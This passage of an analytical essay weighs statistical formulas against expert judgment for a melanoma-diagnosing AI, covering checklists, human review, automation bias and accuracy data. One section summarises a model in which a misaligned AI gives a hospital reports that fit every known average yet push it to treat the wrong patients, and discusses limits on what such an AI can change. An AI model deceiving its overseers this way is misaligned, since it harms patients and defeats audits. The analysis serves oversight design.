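### Experts who can overrule the formula

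As a compromise between expert judgment and formula, Goldberg showed judges the psychosis rule's result and let them correct it. Every judge would have done better by always following the rule. In a later experiment by Hal Arkes, Dawes and Caryn Christensen, people tried to pick the winners of a baseball award. The researchers told them, correctly, that the candidate whose team finished higher in the standings had won 70% of the time. People who knew a lot about baseball did worse than people who knew little, apparently because they used the rule less often, and both groups did worse on average than the rule alone.

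In *Clinical Detection of Intellectual Deterioration Associated with Brain Damage* (Leli and Filskov, 1984), five experienced clinical psychologists and five interns used intelligence test results to try to identify which of 24 people had brain damage. They judged all the cases unaided, then judged them again after seeing how a statistical rule had classified each one. The rule compared each person's score with the score expected from their education and occupation. The rule alone classified 20 of the 24 cases correctly, or 83%.

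| Cases right out of 24 | Unaided | With the rule's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Interns | 15 (63%) | 16 (67%) |
| Clinicians | 14 (58%) | 18 (75%) |

The 1989 *Science* review reports 68% for the interns with the rule, slightly different from the original figure. More importantly, Leli and Filskov counted a case as right for a group only if at least four of its five members got it right, a requirement that did not apply to the rule. Individually, two clinicians with access to the rule did as well as the rule, and a third beat it by one case. The difference between the clinicians' 18 and the rule's 20 could also have been due to chance. The study is good evidence that unaided clinicians did worse than the rule, but not that clinicians reduced the rule's accuracy when they had access to it.

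Dawes also tested exceptions at the University of Oregon, where the psychology department had decided to automatically reject applicants for graduate study whose grades and test scores fell below a cut-off. He told the admissions committee that it would see only applicants who had passed, then slipped in some who had failed but seemed to have special strengths. The committee didn't notice, and it rated none of them highly enough to have a real chance of admission. Dawes explained that for each of these applicants there was another with a similar strength and better scores. The test showed that the cut-off rarely changed the committee's decisions, but it didn't measure how the rejected applicants would have done as students.

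Dawes and colleagues acknowledge that researchers had tested overrides in only a few settings. The early experiments are reasonable evidence against letting experts overrule a formula whenever they choose, but more recent experiments with doctors and AI are more relevant to an AI in a clinic.

### The broken-leg case

Meehl knew that a formula could miss something decisive. In his example, a formula gives a professor an 84% chance of going to the cinema on Friday night. Then a researcher learns that the professor broke a leg a few days ago and is in a hip cast. The formula doesn't account for broken legs because they are rare, but anyone who knows about the cast should ignore the formula.

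Grove and Meehl conclude that experts who think they have found a broken leg are usually wrong. They are answering the objection that each decisive fact may be rare, but there are so many kinds that together they could affect a lot of patients. Suppose an expert and a formula each give a yes-or-no answer for 1,000 patients and agree on 900. Their accuracy can differ only on the other 100, where exactly one of them is right each time. If the expert is right in 60 of these cases and the formula in 40, the expert finishes 20 ahead overall. So if experts were usually right when they disagreed with the formula, they would finish ahead in the studies, and they hardly ever do.

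That conclusion is a little too strong. By the same arithmetic, in studies where experts and the formula did about equally well, the experts gained about as much by departing from the formula as they lost. Grove and Meehl also point out that many disagreements have nothing to do with special facts. The expert may just have weighed the ordinary facts badly or inconsistently, and these mistakes could hide a smaller number of good overrides. They knew of no study that had separated the mistakes from the good overrides. They advised overruling a formula occasionally, for a very clear reason.

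The hip cast is a good reason to overrule a prediction because anyone can verify it and everyone knows how it affects a person's plans. Few facts in medicine are so clear. If an AI flags a dark spot and the doctor wipes it off with a damp cloth, the doctor should overrule the AI, because the spot was ink. A low score on a melanoma checklist is a much weaker reason, since doctors can disagree about whether a border is irregular and some melanomas have smooth borders. An auditor who rejects the AI's verdict on the 4-millimetre mole because it scores 0 on the checklist doesn't have evidence as clear as the cast or the ink.

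### From the checklist to the AI

Most of this research favours simple rules over experts, which supports using the checklists. Some of the successful formulas were cruder than the Glasgow seven-point checklist, and some were developed in a similar way. Grove and Meehl describe a 1941 scale for predicting how patients with schizophrenia would respond to shock therapy. It had 30 items, some of them psychiatrists' vague impressions, and its developer assigned the weights by judgement after reading earlier studies. Among patients who went into remission, the scale had correctly predicted the result for 90% and the psychiatrists for 52%. A doctor inclined to trust instinct over a tested checklist should take results like these seriously.

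The evidence for formulas gives less support to the ABCDE checklist, which doesn't combine its criteria into a score. Two doctors can agree on every criterion and still reach different conclusions, so the checklist leaves much of the inconsistency that formulas avoid.

But checklists should be preferred only while they are the most accurate method. Burgess's count and Goldberg's rule earned their standing by being right more often than the experts. If an AI is right more often than a checklist about the same moles, then by the same standard the AI should be preferred, even though the checklist is more familiar, as the experts' judgment once was.

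Some of Grove and Meehl's replies to clinicians would also apply to people who defend a checklist on such grounds. Clinicians sometimes said that they aimed to understand a patient, not to predict. Grove and Meehl called this immoral, because clinicians are there to make good decisions about people and are spending other people's money. They also rejected the suggestion that clinical judgment and formulas complement each other. If a formula predicts that an applicant will do well at dental school and the dean's committee predicts the opposite, the school still has to decide whether to admit the applicant. Sending a disputed mole for review can provide new information, but someone still has to decide whether to remove it.

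### Recht's proof and his objection

Recht argues that Meehl's result follows almost automatically from how Meehl set up the contest. Suppose each patient has recorded data, x. A method makes a prediction, p, for each patient, and the outcome, y, is 1 if the mole is a melanoma and 0 if not. The judges choose a penalty, S(p, y), in advance to measure how bad each prediction was. The best method is the one with the lowest average penalty over all N patients.

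Patients with identical data must get identical predictions, because the method has nothing by which to distinguish them. The judges can therefore sort the patients into groups with the same data. If n is the number of patients in a group and q is the share of them with melanoma, then

average penalty = the sum over all groups of (n/N) × [q × S(p, 1) + (1 − q) × S(p, 0)]

The best prediction for a group is the value of p that minimizes the expression in square brackets. Apart from p, that expression contains only the penalties and q, the group's melanoma rate, so once the judges have chosen the penalties, the best prediction depends only on q.

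The Brier score, a common penalty for predicted probabilities, is (p − y)², where p is the prediction and y is 1 if the mole is a melanoma and 0 if it isn't. In a group where 10% of the moles are melanomas, predicting 0.1 for every mole gives an average penalty of 0.1 × 0.81 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.09. Predicting 0 gives 0.10, and predicting 0.5 gives 0.25. The best single prediction for a group under the Brier score is always the group's melanoma rate.

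The proof describes the best possible method once all the outcomes are known. Before then, people have to estimate the rates from past patients and hope that future patients will be similar. An expert could in principle estimate them better than a badly made formula. The proof also assumes that everyone has the same data. A doctor who knows that the mole has doubled in size can put the patient in a different group, with a different rate.

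Recht objects that the people evaluating the methods determine which one wins when they choose how to score them. He calls this "metrical determinism". The melanoma example shows how much the choice can matter. If every mistake counts the same, the best verdict for a group with a 10% melanoma rate is "benign", which is right nine times out of ten. If a missed melanoma counts 20 times as much as a needless referral, referring everyone is better whenever 20 × q is greater than 1 − q, where q is the melanoma rate. That is true when q is above about 5%, so everyone in the same group should now see a specialist. The recommendation changes even though the data do not, and no amount of data could establish how many needless referrals a missed melanoma should count for.

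Average scores also leave things out. Recht worries that experts lose their skills when they defer to software, and that officials and doctors lose the discretion to consider benefits that nobody records. He also writes that, for the person affected, the individual effect matters more than the average one.

Grove and Meehl imagine a patient who asks how often an operation succeeds and how many people die from it. The doctor who recommended the operation replies that the patient is unique and shouldn't worry about statistics. That would reassure nobody, because the success rate is the best guide the patient has to their own chances. Grove and Meehl also argue that an expert who prefers a less accurate method because it feels warmer is putting the expert's feelings ahead of the patient's good.

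This argument is persuasive where patients and judges want the same thing, and most people with a suspicious mole want to know whether it is cancer. It doesn't answer Recht's point about values. Someone who wants the AI to follow a checklist so that patients can challenge its decisions could accept all 136 studies and still object, because accuracy is only part of what they want. But they should still give patients an estimate of how many melanomas the AI would miss because of that requirement.

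### Does human-like reasoning limit an AI?

More recently, Brian Cheung (2026) argued that making an AI work like a human may stop it from becoming better than one. His post, *Beneficial Misalignment*, appeared on the blog of Tomaso Poggio's laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and the argument is sometimes called Poggio's. Cheung writes mainly about researchers who want the inner workings of artificial networks to resemble those of the brain. He argues that resemblance is a useful sign of competence while an AI is no better than people, but that forcing a system to process information exactly as humans do implicitly limits it to the human level. His main example is AlphaGo's Move 37, which a human had about a 1 in 10,000 chance of playing. He thinks researchers should ask whether an AI achieves the goals people care about, not whether it thinks like a person.

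This goes too far as a general claim about reasoning. Goldberg's equations copied the judges' weights and still outperformed the judges, so a system can beat people at their own method just by being more consistent. Go is also an unusually favourable example. The rules determine who has won, and AlphaGo could play as many practice games as its developers had the computing power to run. The move looked brilliant because AlphaGo won, but a clinic may wait years to learn whether a surprising diagnosis was right.

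The argument is stronger against a fixed checklist, because a checklist discards information. In the invented clinic with 1,000 moles, 770 scored below 3 on the seven-point checklist and 10 of those were melanomas. An AI that must follow the checklist's verdict has to clear all 770. Now suppose the AI can use other details in the photographs to pick out 70 of these moles, of which 7 are melanomas. The remaining 700 include 3. If a missed melanoma again counts as 20 and a needless referral as 1, the total penalties are:

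- clearing all 770 moles: 10 missed melanomas, for a penalty of 200
- referring the 70 that the AI picked out: 63 needless referrals and 3 missed melanomas, for a penalty of 123

The AI does better because it can give different answers about moles that the checklist treats alike. If the estimates of the melanoma rates are reliable, extra detail can never make the best possible verdicts worse, since the AI could always ignore it. But the estimates may not be reliable. Grove and Meehl note that ten yes-or-no facts divide patients into 1,024 groups, many of which may contain very few people. A photograph contains far more than ten facts. An AI can find a pattern that distinguishes the 70 moles in its training data but doesn't help predict melanoma in the next thousand patients, in which case the checklist would have been the better guide.

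### Why an AI needs its own record

None of the older studies tested a modern AI, and their results don't carry over just because an AI is also a computer program. Grove and Meehl warn that a computer can mechanically apply a procedure that has no statistical basis. A chatbot that diagnoses moles from photographs might never have learned from a large set of moles with known outcomes. It may also give different answers when a doctor submits the same photograph twice, in which case it lacks the consistency that helped simple formulas win.

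Grove and Meehl wrote that a clinician who believes they are better than the formula "is not entitled to assert such superiority without collecting track record data." An AI's developer should meet the same standard by testing the finished system on moles it has not trained on, from patients like those it will serve, and comparing its results with the checklist's on the same moles. The test also has to be large, because a difference such as 18 versus 20 correct answers out of 24 would be very weak evidence that one is better.

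A good record counts most on the kind of question Meehl had in mind, such as whether a mole is a melanoma. That question has two possible answers, and a pathologist can usually settle it. Meehl thought human expertise was indispensable for open-ended questions, such as how to help a frightened patient decide about surgery. He also required machine-readable data, a condition that excludes much less now than it did in 1954. Recht notes that language models can now process detailed medical records, so the AI may have access to some of what only the doctor at the bedside used to know.

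Judging an AI by its past results also assumes that future cases will resemble past ones. Recht warns that statistical rules can lose accuracy quickly as populations change, and that some medical risk scores stay in use for decades although they stop working well within years. Checklists become outdated too, as the 6-millimetre criterion from the 1980s shows. Dawes and colleagues argue, however, that people can update a formula as new results come in, whereas clinicians seldom learn systematically how their predictions turned out. But updates make an auditor's job harder. If a developer retrains an AI in March, its results from January come from a system that the clinic no longer uses.

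Even with a large and recent record, an auditor has to choose which past cases to count. Grove and Meehl illustrate this with Meehl's chance of dying within a year. Insurers had plenty of data on white men aged 75. Taking account of Meehl's damaged heart valve raised the estimated risk, and adding that he walked five miles a day and had given up smoking lowered it again. Each added fact made the comparison group more like Meehl but also smaller. In the case of the 4-millimetre mole, the AI's record on all moles may be large but consist mostly of bigger and more obvious ones. The auditor needs its record on small, symmetrical, evenly brown moles, which may include only a handful of melanomas.

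## The case for using human rules only to prompt a review

A clinic may have to act on an AI's verdict about a small, symmetrical mole before the AI has much of a record on such moles. People who take a middle view would apply the ABCDE criteria separately, after the AI has given its verdict, rather than train the AI on them or make it follow them. If the criteria and the verdict agree, the clinic acts on the verdict. If they conflict, a dermatologist examines the mole or the patient has a further test.

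In the running example, the AI flags the 4-millimetre mole and the four visible criteria do not. The dermatologist who reviews the mole can look at it through a dermatoscope, photograph it again in three months, or remove it and send it to a pathologist.

If a rule is used only to prompt a review, a poor rule mostly wastes reviewers' time. But when the AI and the rule make the same mistake, their agreement triggers no review, so nobody catches it. Reviewers must also be able to tell which of the AI's verdicts to overrule, and much of the evidence on whether they can is discouraging.

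### Correcting an AI after training

Rodemann, Garcés Arias and colleagues (2025), in *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment*, make a statistical argument for keeping human habits out of an AI's training and correcting the AI later. They define alignment as any process that changes a model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) by comparing the model with some human target. They sort alignment methods by when the change happens and where the target comes from.

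| | Target: observed human behaviour | Target: axioms stated in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Before deployment | Against (e.g. training on people's ratings of answers) | In favour (e.g. training on a written set of principles) |
| During or after deployment | In favour (e.g. inspecting a trained model and adjusting it) | In favour (e.g. enforcing explicit rules on a running system) |

The objection applies to only one of the four combinations, which is building observed behaviour into the model before anyone uses it. The main reason given is that observed behaviour comes from a usually skewed sample of people and situations. Collecting more of the same data doesn't help, because the larger sample has the same gaps. In a melanoma clinic, for example, the recorded diagnoses cover only moles that worried somebody enough to have them examined.

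People also react to the AI. A dermatologist who has read an AI's verdicts for a year may start to judge moles differently, so the next round of training data would partly reflect the AI's influence. A system fitted to human behaviour may also miss patterns that people do not notice. Rodemann and colleagues point to AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go without human games and became stronger than the version trained on them.

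Proponents accept correction after training mainly because it is easier to see than correction during training. A bias that enters during training mixes with everything else the model has learned and is hard to separate out. Once the model is finished, a person can inspect an explanation of how it works, object to something specific and have a developer change it.

Their own experiment gives this argument little support. They compared two ways of choosing each next word in text from GPT-2 XL, an old language model. One method scored higher for resemblance to human writing, and the other scored higher for coherence and variety. Human judges preferred the second method, by 66% to 34% on coherence and 59% to 41% on fluency. But the researchers applied both scores to a model that was already trained, so if anything, the result counts against using observed behaviour after training, a practice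 they accept. They also acknowledge that training on human feedback has made language models perform better at lower cost.

### Is ABCDE an axiom?

Transitivity, the axiom that Rodemann and colleagues discuss most, is the rule that someone who prefers x to y and y to z should prefer x to z. People agree with this when they think about it, but they often break it when they face many options. An AI that followed the axiom would do what they meant to do, without the mistakes it would pick up by copying their choices.

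The ABCDE list has the form of an axiom, because it is short, public and in writing, but its content comes from observed practice. New York dermatologists compiled it from what they recognised by eye and what their university's records happened to contain, so it has the sampling problems that Rodemann and colleagues warn about. Rodemann and colleagues also allow axioms to draw on observations, so the list might qualify by the letter of their definition. But it differs from an axiom such as transitivity, which concerns what it is to be consistent and which no number of patients could refute. The diameter criterion makes a claim about tumours, and a 4-millimetre melanoma is evidence against it.

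Training an AI on the list would build those problems into the AI. A clinic that keeps the list outside the AI can drop the diameter criterion without retraining it.

Some requirements for judging moles are like axioms. Turning a photograph upside down or submitting it twice should not change the verdict. An auditor can insist on both requirements without knowing anything about melanoma, and developers could safely train an AI to meet them.

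The fourfold split does not settle whether a conflict should lead to a review or a veto. A clinic that blocked every verdict that ABCDE didn't support would be enforcing explicit rules on a running system, which Rodemann and colleagues favour in general. But a review is preferable here because ABCDE is often wrong.

### Limiting what an AI can change

An AI might also be hostile to its users, who might not be able to tell. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) models a decision-maker, here a hospital, that knows what share of its patients need a risky treatment but not which ones. The hospital can give an AI extra facts about the patients, and the AI reports how those facts relate to the need for treatment. The hospital then treats everyone whose reported chance of needing it is at least one half. Each correct treatment scores 1, each needless one scores −1, and leaving a patient untreated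 scores 0. An aligned AI reports the truth and a misaligned one tries to do harm, but the hospital can check only whether the report fits what it already knows.

Suppose 40% of patients need the treatment, and the extra fact separates them exactly from the 60% who don't. An aligned AI reports this, and the hospital's average score is 0.4. A misaligned AI reports that nobody in the smaller group needs treatment and that two-thirds of the larger group do. This report matches the known total, since 0.6 × 2/3 = 0.4, so the hospital treats the 60% who don't need it and scores −0.6.

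An AI can therefore agree with every established average and still be wrong about each patient. An audit that checks only whether the AI's verdicts fit known patterns would miss these errors.

The hospital can still limit how many patients the AI affects. If 25% of patients need treatment and the extra fact singles out only 1% of all patients, the AI can cause needless treatment for at most that 1%. It cannot get the other 99% treated, because the hospital would have to believe that at least half of them needed it. That would be more than 49% of all patients, and the hospital knows that only 25% need treatment.

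When fewer than a third of patients need treatment, each extra patient the AI can influence raises the best-case gain and the worst-case loss equally. The AI should get enough information to sort every patient if the hospital puts more weight on the best case, and no information if the hospital puts more weight on the worst. When the share who need treatment is between one-third and two-thirds, a misaligned AI has more room to mislead, and a compromise may be best. In the example where 40% need treatment, full trust could gain 0.4 or lose 0.6, while the compromise could gain or lose about 0.2.

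Fudenberg and Liang then let the hospital choose how informative the extra facts could be. If at most a third of patients need treatment and the hospital is fairly unsure about the AI, the hospital should choose facts that can identify patients who definitely need treatment and leave everyone else in one pool. In their words, evidence can then be "decisive for treatment but never against it". A melanoma clinic could do the same by letting the AI add moles to the list for removal but not take off any a doctor had put there.

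Fudenberg and Liang's formula gives only weak support for doing this in practice. If we read the weight on the worst case as the probability that the AI is misaligned, and 5% of patients need treatment, the compromise is best only when that probability is between about 47% and 53%. The scoring also treats a needless treatment as being as bad as a correct one is good, but a small scar does much less harm than catching a cancer early does good. Most faulty medical AIs are probably mistaken rather than hostile, and Fudenberg and Liang say that partly aligned systems need further work.

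More generally, people can hand over some decisions without handing over all of them. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion using a different model. In that model, it can be rational to delegate particular kinds of problem to a sufficiently accurate AI even if its values differ moderately from people's, but delegating everything requires nearly perfect alignment.

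Sending conflicts to a dermatologist limits the AI in much the same way, because the AI can depart from the rule only if the dermatologist agrees. But if the dermatologist always agrees, the review does not limit the AI.

### Cases that look the same to an algorithm

Early studies of experts overruling formulas gave little reason to expect human reviewers to do well. But an expert who does worse than an algorithm on average may still do better on some identifiable group of patients. In *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024) propose a way to find such groups.

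They look for a group, S, within which no algorithm of a given kind can separate the sick from the healthy. Let X be the data about a patient, Y the true outcome and f(X) an algorithm's prediction. The patients in S are indistinguishable if, for every algorithm f under consideration,

|Cov(f(X), Y | X in S)| ≤ ε

Cov is the covariance, which measures how much two quantities rise and fall together, and ε is a small tolerance. Within S, a higher prediction is almost unrelated to whether the patient is sick. If an expert's opinions vary with the outcome there, the expert must have information that the predictions lack. Alur and colleagues prove that a straight-line formula using only the expert's opinion then has a lower average squared error in S than any of the algorithms. The improvement is at least four times the square of the covariance between opinion and outcome, minus 2ε.

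One study tested eight algorithms from a public competition and three radiologists on 500 chest X-rays. The task was to spot atelectasis, a partly or fully collapsed lung. Overall, the radiologists did no better than the algorithms. But among the 148 patients (29.6%) whom all eight algorithms classified as positive, every radiologist's verdicts correlated better with the right answers than any algorithm's.

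| Verdicts on the 148 patients | Sick patients flagged | Healthy patients cleared |
|---|---|---|
| All eight algorithms | 100% | 0% |
| Radiologist 1 | 84.0% | 42.9% |
| Radiologist 2 | 72.6% | 47.6% |
| Radiologist 3 | 93.4% | 19.0% |

The radiologists cleared many of the algorithms' false alarms but also missed between 7% and 27% of the sick patients. If a missed case is much worse than a false alarm, a hospital might prefer the algorithms despite the radiologists' advantage. Answers were also scored against the majority verdicts of five other radiologists, so the three being tested may have scored better because they shared their colleagues' habits. A pathologist's report on a mole would be a fairer standard.

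In a second test, people looked at photographs of groups who had tried an escape room and guessed whether each group had got out. An algorithm was right 72.2% of the time, and the most accurate set of people was right 67.3% of the time. But among groups that the algorithm rated about equally likely to have escaped, people's guesses were still somewhat correlated with whether they had.

This suggests a better way to choose cases for review than looking for conflicts with ABCDE. A clinic could take past cases in which the AI gave about the same chance of melanoma and check whether dermatologists had been able to tell which moles were cancerous. Where they had, a review of similar cases is worth paying for. Dermatologists might well succeed with small moles, because they can ask the patient whether the mole has changed, while the AI has only the photograph.

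### Sending people the doubtful cases

Cases can also be sent to people based on the AI's own confidence. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues tested this at Google DeepMind in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) on a different task, checking whether AI-written sentences were factually accurate. They used 1,918 sentences whose accuracy had already been carefully checked. A fact-checking AI judged each sentence 50 times, and the researchers measured its confidence as the share of usable runs that agreed with the majority.

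The AI was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for individual human raters. The researchers then gave people the 280 sentences on which the AI's confidence was 62% or less. On those sentences, the AI was right 60.5% of the time, and the majority verdict of several raters was right 71.3% of the time. Using people's verdicts for those 280 sentences and the AI's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

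The researchers also showed raters different parts of the AI's work. When raters saw the AI's verdict with its reasoning or its confidence, they did worse than unaided raters on sentences the AI had got wrong. Showing only the search results and quotations the AI had found worked best. Raters then did better than unaided raters where the AI was right (79.3% against 71.3%) and no worse where it was wrong (64.0% against 61.5%). With this help, the combined system reached 91.3%.

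Practice may explain part of that last gain, because some raters had taken part in earlier rounds. In a later round, unaided raters improved to 82.7%. The evidence no longer helped them, and seeing the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate. Dividing the sentences by confidence still worked, giving 90.3%. Jain and colleagues call the best arrangement a "moving target".

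For the 4-millimetre mole, the experiment suggests showing a dermatologist the structure the AI found at its edge and leaving out the word "melanoma". It also suggests that a conflict with ABCDE may be the wrong trigger for a review. An AI may be very confident and correct in flagging a mole that the criteria clear, or unsure about one where it agrees with them.

### Doctors and AI together

Outside such carefully designed systems, a person and an AI together usually do better than the person alone but worse than the better of the two. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, combined 106 experiments in medicine and other fields. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), the combinations did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone but 0.23 worse than the better of the two. The result depended heavily on whether the person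 or the AI was better alone. Combining them gained 0.46 over people alone when people were better, but lost 0.54 compared with the AI alone when the AI was better.

A larger and more recent analysis, *AutoAnalysis* (2026), finds the same pattern. Across 1,955 comparisons, people with AI did 0.53 better than people alone. In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did 0.35 worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. The studies vary enormously, so these averages are a poor guide to any one clinic. They still count against the middle view, because the people who most want to know whether to audit an AI against ABCDE are those whose AI may outperform the reviewers.

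Trials with doctors are mostly consistent with this. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors worked through written cases, and half of the doctors used a language model. The median diagnostic score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors who worked without it.

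Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, ran a larger trial with a stronger model. They asked 101 American doctors to write plans for six cases each: two with no AI, two with GPT-5.4 and two with any tool they liked. The cases came from real questions that general doctors had sent to specialists. Doctors wrote better plans with AI than without it, but their plans were still not as good as those that leading AI systems wrote alone. Doctors often left out good advice from the model. If they had added everything GPT-5.4 suggested, the combined plans would have scored higher than either the plans they wrote or the model's, so the doctors knew things that the model missed.

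*Human-AI interaction in skin cancer diagnosis* combined ten studies published up to August 2022. With AI help, clinicians' sensitivity rose from 74.8% to 81.1% and their specificity from 81.5% to 86.1%. Non-dermatologists gained the most. These figures show that AI can help doctors, but they don't compare doctors with the AI alone, which is the comparison that matters for deciding who should make the final decision.

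People and AI can do better together than either does alone if neither has to defer to the other. In *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025) pooled separate diagnoses from doctors and language models. According to the Max Planck Society's summary, the study covered more than 2,100 written cases, and mixed groups were the most accurate because people and models tend to make different mistakes. A clinic could use this by having the dermatologist record an opinion before seeing the AI's. But Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) analysed 52 studies in *Human-AI teaming in healthcare* and found greater benefits when clinicians saw the case and the AI's output at the same time, so the best order is still unclear.

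### Trusting the AI too much or too little

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice despite evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. Experience clearly did not make them immune, though the size of the drop may differ with a real product because the researchers had invented the suggestions.

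An AI's reasons can make the problem worse. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 dermatology doctors answer written questions, then showed them an AI's answer with citations and let them change their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, as the doctors corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. In 48 cases, the doctor had initially been right and the AI wrong. Doctors kept their correct answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought no citation supported the AI, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did. The numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign good and bad citations at random. Still, an AI that justified a wrong verdict in familiar terms such as asymmetry and irregular borders might persuade a dermatologist in the same way.

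Doctors can also trust an AI too little. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* reports a talk by Pranav Rajpurkar, whose group studied 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays. The AI was more accurate than 78% of them on a standard measure, yet its help did not improve their average accuracy because they gave its predictions too little weight. Urging reviewers to be sceptical could reduce automation bias but make this problem worse. Rajpurkar's proposal, which resembles Google DeepMind's, is to let the AI handle the cases it is confident about and give the rest to clinicians.

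Reviewers seem to do better when they can check the AI's claims against something. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* reports a trial in which cardiologists found clinically significant fabrications in 6.5% of an AI's responses. Cardiologists working with the AI usually caught these and made fewer errors overall. One fabrication was a heart abnormality that the scan report did not mention, so a cardiologist could catch it by reading the report. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, notes that people defer to an AI more as its output becomes harder to verify.

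A dermatologist can check little by looking again at the same photograph of the 4-millimetre mole. A good review would add the patient's history, a dermatoscope image or a biopsy. A conflict between the AI and the ABCDE criteria is then useful even if the dermatologist reads photographs no better than the AI does, because it prompts a review that adds information neither the AI nor the criteria used.

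### The cost of reviewers' time

Good reviews take time. In the Google DeepMind experiment, each rater with the AI's evidence judged about 15 sentences an hour, and each sentence had roughly six ratings, so the 280 doubtful sentences took about 110 hours. The combined system got about 69 more sentences right than the AI alone, which works out to about an hour and a half of review for each additional correct verdict. That may be reasonable when the case is a melanoma, but it is a lot of time to spend on a harmless mole.

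AI assistance does not reliably save clinicians time. In *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found no overall time saving in the three studies that measured it. Wu and colleagues argue that doctors cannot keep checking AI advice case by case as its volume grows, and expect clinicians to move towards auditing the systems instead.

A clinic that uses the ABCDE criteria to choose cases for review should weigh the benefits against the dermatologists' time the reviews take. Each time the criteria flag a mole that the AI has correctly cleared, the review takes an appointment from another patient, who may have a melanoma.

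## How accurate the melanoma rules are, and how AI compares

Whether such reviews are worth a dermatologist's time depends on how often the criteria and the AI are right. Researchers have tested both, but mostly on different patients, so the results are hard to compare.

### Rules for the dermatoscope

The rules for the dermatoscope have the most data. Harrington and colleagues searched for studies up to May 2015 and found 51, of which 23 tested Stolz's ABCD rule and 18 tested the dermoscopic seven-point checklist. Many studies did not report figures the reviewers needed, so the averages come from fewer studies.

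| Rule and cut-point | Studies | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABCD rule, above 4.75 | 8 | 85% (73–93%) | 72% (65–78%) |
| Seven-point checklist, 3 or more | 11 | 77% (61–88%) | 80% (59–92%) |

The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals, which show how uncertain each average is. The table gives the checklist's cut-point as 3, which nearly all the studies used, not 1 as in the review's abstract.

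In a clinic with 50 melanomas among 1,000 moles, the ABCD rule would miss seven or eight melanomas and flag 266 harmless moles. The checklist would miss 11 or 12 melanomas and flag 190. Neither rule is simply better, because the checklist would flag 76 fewer harmless moles but miss about four more melanomas.

The individual studies varied widely. In four of the studies that applied the ABCD rule with the stricter cut-point of 5.45, sensitivity averaged 85% and specificity 79%. A stricter cut-point can't catch more melanomas in the same group of patients, yet average sensitivity was no lower than at 4.75, so differences between the studies must have hidden the effect of the cut-point.

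The ABCD rule also did better when its developers tested it. In the 1994 study by Nachbar and colleagues, every melanoma scored at least 4.75, whereas in the later studies the rule caught 85% of melanomas on average. Dawes, Faust and Meehl wanted researchers to test formulas on new cases because of this kind of drop.

Only five of the 51 studies took place in primary care, where patients usually first show a mole to a doctor. Most of the others took place in specialist clinics, where another doctor has often already decided that the mole needs a closer look.

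### Rules for the naked eye

Harrington and colleagues found too little data to average results for the naked-eye rules. Three studies of the original Glasgow checklist, with a cut-point of 3, reported sensitivities from 44% to 86% and specificities from 62% to 94%. Only one study gave figures for the revised version, with a sensitivity of 92% and a specificity of 33%. At those rates, a doctor would catch about nine in ten melanomas but also flag two-thirds of harmless moles.

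That was probably Walter and colleagues' 2013 study, which tested both versions at 15 general practices in the east of England. According to Congdon and Davis, only 36 of its 1,436 lesions were melanomas, so a single melanoma changes the sensitivity by almost 3 percentage points. The study also recorded how common each feature was.

| Feature | Melanomas with it | Other lesions with it |
|---|---|---|
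| Irregular colour | 86% | 48% |
| Larger than other moles | 75% | 48% |
| Change in size | 72% | 48% |
| Irregular border | 69% | 33% |
| Itch or altered sensation | 25% | 28% |
| Oozing or crusting | 19% | 10% |
| Inflammation | 17% | 9% |

Itching was slightly more common in the other lesions than in the melanomas. In the running example, an itch raised the 4-millimetre mole's score from 2 to 3, which led to a referral, but on these figures the itch gave the doctor no reason to be more worried.

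The lesions came from an earlier trial of a computerised diagnostic tool. *Visual inspection for diagnosing cutaneous melanoma in adults*, a Cochrane review by Dinnes, Deeks and colleagues (2018), reports much better results for the revised checklist in what appears to be the same trial, with a sensitivity of 94%, from 18 melanomas, and a specificity of 80%. The cut-point may explain the difference. Dinnes and colleagues used 3, while Harrington and colleagues list 1, which would flag any mole with a single feature. Since 48% of the lesions that weren't melanomas had irregular colour, a cut-point of 1 could clear at most 52% of them.

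ABCDE has no agreed cut-point, but researchers have measured the accuracy of each letter. Caraviello, Nazzaro and colleagues (2025), in *Melanoma Skin Cancer*, give these figures:

| Criterion | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Asymmetry | 57% | 72% |
| Border irregularity | 57% | 71% |
| Colour variation | 65% | 59% |
| Diameter | 90% | 63% |
| Evolution | 84% | 90% |

Evolution is the only criterion with high figures in both columns. Diameter catches most melanomas but misses any that are only 4 millimetres across. Evolution also looks much better here than change in size did in the English practices, where almost half of the other lesions had reportedly changed. Patients may often visit their doctor because a mole has changed, which would make change less useful for distinguishing dangerous moles from the rest.

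### Melanomas without the usual signs

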